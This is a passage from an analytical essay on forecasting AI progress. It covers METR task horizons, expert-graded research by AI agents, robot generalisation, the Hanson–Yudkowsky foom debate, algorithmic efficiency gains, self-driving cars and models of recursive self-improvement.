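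METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, none involves working with others, and few penalise mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such tasks with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the 80 per cent horizon on that work grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

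### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody has a program that can score how good a research idea is. Kirgis and his colleagues therefore tested agents on two real research questions and had human experts grade the results. The questions came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model like TabPFN, the pretrained learner for tables, no longer resemble the data it was working from before.

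Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, including surveying earlier work, repairing broken computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the TabPFN paper got 1, both clear rejections.

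The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents gave up on ideas after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried several detectors, failed each time and decided to argue that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a 'proof by example' fallacy". Other AI systems criticised the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

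The harness probably doesn't explain all of this. The agents could have started again with a fresh helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The researchers also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But Sol used up its whole budget in just over two days, and again its experiments were too small and its paper contained nothing new.

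Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and GPT-6 Astra came out later. The result is good evidence about the models they tested but weaker evidence about those available by the end of 2026.

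METR's updated tests, which use longer and more open-ended tasks, support the same conclusion. It published them in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

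Kirgis and colleagues provide a small hint that training on checkable tasks helps somewhat with other work. In trial runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed earlier research and wrote much worse papers. Developers train this kind of reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, but here it improved work that has none. Even with reasoning on, the agents didn't produce an acceptable paper. Progress on checkable tasks could therefore overstate progress elsewhere. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but warned that such tasks may overstate the real improvement.

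A direct experiment would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing. One would practise only on tasks that a program can mark, while the other would spend part of its time on open-ended work graded by experts. If both improved equally at new open-ended work, practice on tasks a program can mark would be enough. If only the second improved, the missing ingredient would be good scores, which people could be paid to provide. If neither improved, there would be more reason to suspect the algorithm.

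AI reviewers might eventually provide those scores more cheaply. The model that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended accepting one, but both final papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the model can tell good papers from bad ones would require including some good papers.

### Robots in unfamiliar settings

*X2Real* (2026) tests robot controllers on simulated tabletop tasks, both in conditions like those they were trained in and in unfamiliar ones. All four general-purpose controllers did worse in the unfamiliar conditions. The success rate of the developers' own model fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent. A second score, for how far the robot got through each task, fell less, from 67.3 to 56.6.

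Small errors at each step could produce this pattern. If the robot must complete five equally difficult steps, it has to succeed at each one about 88 per cent of the time to finish the whole task 54 per cent of the time. At 81 per cent per step, it finishes about 34 per cent of the time, though it still gets through much of the task.

Real robots can do better when the changes are mild. In *WLA³* (2026), a robot attempted six tasks after its developers had moved objects or changed the lighting or background. It succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5, a well-known general controller. But both had trained on demonstrations of those tasks, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

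*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) says that general controllers still struggle in ordinary places, where things such as camera angles, table heights and the wording of instructions vary. Measuring performance across all this variation would take a long time. Five such factors with five possible values each give 3,125 combinations. At two minutes per trial, testing each combination once would take about 104 hours for a single task.

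Missing data is the obvious explanation, since robots have nothing like the internet to learn from. Researchers could check this by training the same controller in 10, 100 and 1,000 different homes, keeping the total number of demonstrations constant, and testing it in new ones. If the drop in success shrank steadily as the number of homes grew, the robot had lacked varied training data. If the drop levelled off well above zero, more homes wouldn't be enough, and a better world model or better sensors might help more.

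### Whether scale shortens the list

An optimist can reply that lists like this one have always looked convincing, and that larger models have kept shortening them. In March 2023, the list would have included an hour of unaided programming. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4, released that month, could complete tasks that take a programmer four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take twelve hours.

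Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game is a second example. In March 2026, general models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests this ability. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness in September. These gains suggest that the weakness seen in the spring was not permanent.

Both examples are impressive, but both come from tasks with clear rules and automatic scores. In a 2025 post, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus disputed the claim that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take people over an hour. A twelve-hour horizon on tidy software tasks doesn't refute him, and the two rejected papers give his doubts some support. AI can also do well on a test long before it has the ability the test is meant to measure. According to Second Thoughts'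 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models beat people at a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

The examples also don't show that scale was the cause. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, developers added computing power, but also reinforcement learning, long reasoning, new training environments and better harnesses. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and measure each weakness separately. Cho and colleagues did something close to this for forgetting. Within one family of models, their method recovered a growing share of the lost ability as the models got larger. But ordinary training still caused the forgetting, and reducing it required a change in method.

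## How much work follows a breakthrough, and what that means for forecasts

If the weaknesses of current systems all come from one flaw in how they learn, a small team could find the fix and get far ahead of everyone else within months. If they come from a hundred unrelated problems, general intelligence is more likely to arrive gradually, and many companies will share in the progress, because nobody will be first to solve every problem. Forecasts of when AI will match people, and of who will control it, depend heavily on how much work is left after the main discovery.

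Suppose a system's quality depends on one choice worth 100 points, and each team has an even chance of getting it right. Half the teams score 100 and half score 0. If quality instead depends on 100 independent choices worth one point each, the average is still 50, but about 96 per cent of teams score between 40 and 60, so even the best team is only slightly ahead.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

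Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work, and offered Douglas Engelbart as the closest real case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

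Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of the tools' builders and users. He accepted some exceptions, but counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky thought the right comparison was the human brain. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor could use what it produced in its next round of work, and that this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. A mouse lets an engineer edit a little faster but doesn't make him a better engineer. An AI that improved its own ability to design AI would also be better at making the next improvement.

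That argument depends on whether a few discoveries could improve intelligence. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page on the dispute, lists the usual evidence that they could, including the limited size of the human genome and the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans can do physics and accountancy, which chimpanzees don't do, after a fairly short period of separate evolution, so whatever evolution added must help with many subjects.

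But this doesn't tell us how many things evolution added. The changes could include new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones and bigger brains, but nobody knows how many there were, according to a passage from the website Arbital quoted on the wiki. Hanson said the main disagreement was over "the lumpiness and number of key insights" that general AI would need. He said a dataset of software projects could persuade sceptics like him if it showed AI programs gaining from unusually large jumps.

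### How concentrated the gains have been

Earlier researchers estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 20, the gain is 5. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most changes had a gain of less than 2. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one item at a time and carries a memory forward), had a gain of 7.9. Multiplying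 the separate gains gives 21.7, so the benefits of the inventions partly overlap.

A factor of 7.9 is far below 22,000. The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation, from a factor of about 8 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. They extrapolated these curves to the amount of computation developers were using in 2023.

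| Change | Gain at 2023 levels of computation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

(Because the gains multiply, the shares are of the logarithm of the total.)

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the progress, which seems to support the view that a few insights matter most. But most of the transformer's benefit came after it appeared, as developers bought more chips. Its advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computation, and would have been less than tenfold on a small computer. A single deep insight can thus produce years of gradual progress, with the largest gains going to whoever has the most computing power rather than to a small team.

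The figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights. They also depend heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with size, although the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference in scaling was raised or lowered by 25 per cent. The study leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and stops before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

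It also didn't test better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in the training text. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation of their result, data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, and work on the models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most software progress might be due to better data. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. If better data does explain most of the gains, Hanson's side looks stronger, because small improvements accumulate in work like cleaning up web pages.

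### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a far more sudden change than the history of language models suggests. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has discovered. His main evidence is the cortex, whose learning algorithm he calls basically the secret sauce of human intelligence. In his earlier writing, he assumed something similar only for the sake of argument.

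In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes gives the example of an AI running a restaurant. People who expect language models to manage this tend to imagine collecting emails and files from successful restaurants, or building a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in, though no human owner has ever needed either. An AI with the missing core would learn the job roughly as a person does, and most of the remaining work in each field, which takes so much labour today, would disappear.

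Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, which means working things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human-level ability, and that the change from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would take at most two years. But he thinks this kind of AI is "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

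The argument for so little remaining work is that Byrnes's learner couldn't imitate people as a language model does. A language model becomes useful early because it copies what people have written, and it then has trouble going beyond them. Byrnes's learner would have to work its way up, like AlphaZero, which started with random moves. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from becoming useful, so most of the difficult research would happen before outsiders noticed.

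In the longest reply beneath the essay, the commenter accepts that a simple core might exist but denies that it would arrive all at once. They expect somebody to build a worse version first and combine it with language models, making the change more gradual. The core of a modern language model would also fit into a 30-page guide, they write, but developing such models took years of research. They estimate that going from skilled play at Go to play far beyond any human's took 30 to 300 times as much computation.

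Whether that is a lot depends on the starting point. If human-level AI needed one of today's largest data centres, 300 more would take years to build. If it needed only a gaming card, as Byrnes estimates, a university department could afford 300. His forecast of a sudden arrival therefore depends at least as much on his estimate of the computation needed as on the simplicity of the core, and he refers readers to other work that defends the estimate.

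Another reader of the essay questioned whether anyone will find the core soon, pointing out that neuroscientists have been looking for a long time without success. Someone else replied that experiments have only recently become affordable, and that a training run using very roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime costs about $200,000 now and should cost about $30,000 in five years.

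The findings about transformers don't refute Byrnes, because he expects a different kind of learner. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he attributes the long run of efficiency gains to features of language models that a brain-like system wouldn't share, especially their reliance on data and computation. That may be true, but it also means that almost nothing in the record of existing AI can test his forecast before the new learner appears.

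### Self-driving cars

Driving shows how long the remaining work can take without a learner like the one Byrnes describes. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 per cent of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the researchers inside worked the pedals. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a competition run by the US military's research agency. Google started its own project in 2009. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix.

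It took 25 years to get from a car that steered itself nearly all the way across America to one that the public could ride in without a driver. The 98 per cent was misleading because it measured distance, and most of those miles were on open highways. A city driver also has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and police officers waving traffic through a red light.

Proving that a car is safe takes time too. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that an automated driver does no worse than one per 100 million, you would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take six years, and 10,000 cars would take about seven months. More money can therefore shorten the test, but a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

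By the end of 2025 Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, but unusual situations still caused trouble. That December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. As engineers solve the common problems, rare events like this make up a growing share of the problems that remain.

Much of the work behind Waymo's service was specific to driving, such as detailed maps and separate programs for spotting other road users and predicting their movements. General models could replace some of this. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental system built around Google's Gemini that turns camera images into a planned path. It could take in only a few frames at a time, didn't use the car's laser sensors and needed a lot of computation. A model trained on internet data may already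 be able to identify a fire engine, but that training doesn't make it react quickly or judge distances accurately.

Hanson's side can take this history as evidence of thousands of small problems that only years of use would reveal. Someone who agrees with Byrnes could answer that a teenager learns to drive in about 50 hours of practice, so the 25 years show only how much work it takes to make up for a system that learns poorly.

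### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team for five years, measures this kind of progress in nines of reliability. A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, a system that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. He says each nine takes about as much work as the one before.

The nines matter most on long tasks. The chance of completing 20 independent steps is $p^{20}$, where $p$ is the reliability of each step.

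| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The second nine turns a system that usually fails into one that usually works, so users might see a sudden breakthrough even if the engineers made steady progress. The third nine looks much less dramatic, but on a task of 1,000 steps, 99.9 per cent reliability per step gives only a 37 per cent chance of success. A fourth nine raises that to 90 per cent.

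If Karpathy is right that every nine takes equal work, a product that needs four nines (99.99 per cent reliability) is only a quarter finished at 90 per cent. This resembles the less optimistic reading of the 80-20 claim, in which the last part takes most of the effort. How much work remains depends on what the product is for, because a self-driving car needs more nines than a tool that suggests restaurants, which can stop at one.

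The calculation is too pessimistic for a system that can correct its own mistakes. If the system fails on one step in ten but catches and repairs nine in ten of those failures, its effective reliability is 99 per cent. One good method of checking could therefore add a nine of reliability across many kinds of task. It would help less in driving, where there is often no chance to repair a mistake, than in programming, where you can usually run the tests again.

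### Whether AI can do the remaining work

All of this matters less if AI can do the remaining work itself, and developers now publish some measures of how close it is to doing so. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

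In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced the same month that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

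These are companies' accounts of themselves, and neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and people did the other 74 per cent at their usual speed, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude's share were 90 per cent, research would be ten times as fast, and all the remaining time would go to the tenth that people still did. If that tenth consists of choosing good questions and recognising weak results, the two rejected papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents suggest that it will be hard to automate.

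Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such help would lead to acceleration that sustains itself, without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Their condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{self}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1$$

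Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The first measures how past progress in algorithms directly affects the rate of new improvements, for example by using up the easy ideas. The second measures how much research speeds up as capability rises, and the third how much capability rises as algorithms improve. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would then make new improvements arrive 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. This is less than double, so percentage growth would slow down. If capability had twice as strong an effect on research, the total would be 1.1 and percentage growth would speed up.

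Cunningham and colleagues then put in real data, using an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of AI into one score. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent, which compounds to a fourfold rise over ten points. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point raises productivity by 9 per cent, which compounds to a rise of about 2.4 times. So the feedback seems too weak to sustain acceleration for now, though they stress that the data are poor and that the gain per point has been increasing.

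In their model, automating AI research completely wouldn't guarantee an explosion. Ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or the researchers could run out of computing power for experiments. The transformer is a reason to doubt that AI could manage without more chips, because a small experiment would have shown little of its eventual advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* nevertheless concludes that such algorithms can support a case for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

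Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI might become excellent at making training more efficient, where a program can measure the result, without getting much better at running a restaurant. It would then do a lot of the remaining work inside the laboratory but much less of the work outside.

### What the forecasts assume

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, tried to work out on its podcast in 2025 why their forecasts differed so much. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5 per cent a year for a couple of years running. Barnett said 10 to 15 years and Erdil said about 35.

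Barnett suggested counting the broad abilities that AI still lacked. AI had become good at games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four abilities were left, another 10 to 15 years might be enough. Erdil replied that developers had increased computation by about nine orders of magnitude while AI gained those three abilities, and couldn't keep up that pace for long. Barnett said this was a very good point.

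Erdil also distrusted the count. He said that people find more separate competences the more closely they look at intelligence, because each one becomes noticeable only when it starts to hold AI back. For example, models had become much better at common-sense questions about stacking and moving objects, without the economic transformation one would expect if that had been the main obstacle. There was no clear trend in agency to extend, so he relied on a broad guess about how hard it might be to repeat what evolution did. This gave him a distant median date, but still about a 15 per cent chance of AI matching the human brain by the end of the decade.

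Erdil did say that he would be impressed, and would change his mind, if models became good at games for which they had no guide. At the time, Claude was struggling to get through a Pokémon game even though it had read many guides to it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 about a year and a half later come fairly close to what he described, though those games are much smaller than Pokémon. Anyone who found Erdil's reasoning convincing in 2025 should probably expect general intelligence somewhat sooner now. He had already shortened his own forecast once, from about 40 years to 30 for an AI that could do any remote job.

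Patel (2025) bases his forecast in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* on whether developers have a system that learns like a person. He takes the industry that builds environments where models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets as a sign that they don't, since such a system would make this approach pointless. He therefore expects less progress than many people do in the short term and explosive progress in the long term. The inference is reasonable, but a company that expected such a system in three years might still pay for environments that improve its product this year.

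Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) leaves more room for AI to overcome the problem. It considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. After looking for bottlenecks of this kind, its author expects them to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

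| Forecaster | What is missing | Forecast, made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | One simple learning method | The new kind of AI in 5 to 25 years |
| Barnett | A few broad abilities | Growth above 5 per cent in 10 to 15 years |
| Erdil | Many separate competences | Growth above 5 per cent in about 35 years |

These dates are for different events, so they aren't directly comparable. But Byrnes, who expects the least remaining work, still allows 25 years, because a simple idea can take a long time to find. A forecaster who believes in a master algorithm should expect faster change once somebody finds it, but needn't expect that change to begin sooner.

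Outsiders mostly have to guess at the numbers that would narrow these differences. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they split research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. It would also help to know how many hours of human work each new model needs before it is useful in an unfamiliar field. If that number fell sharply with each generation, the remaining work would be shrinking even if the list of unsolved problems grew.
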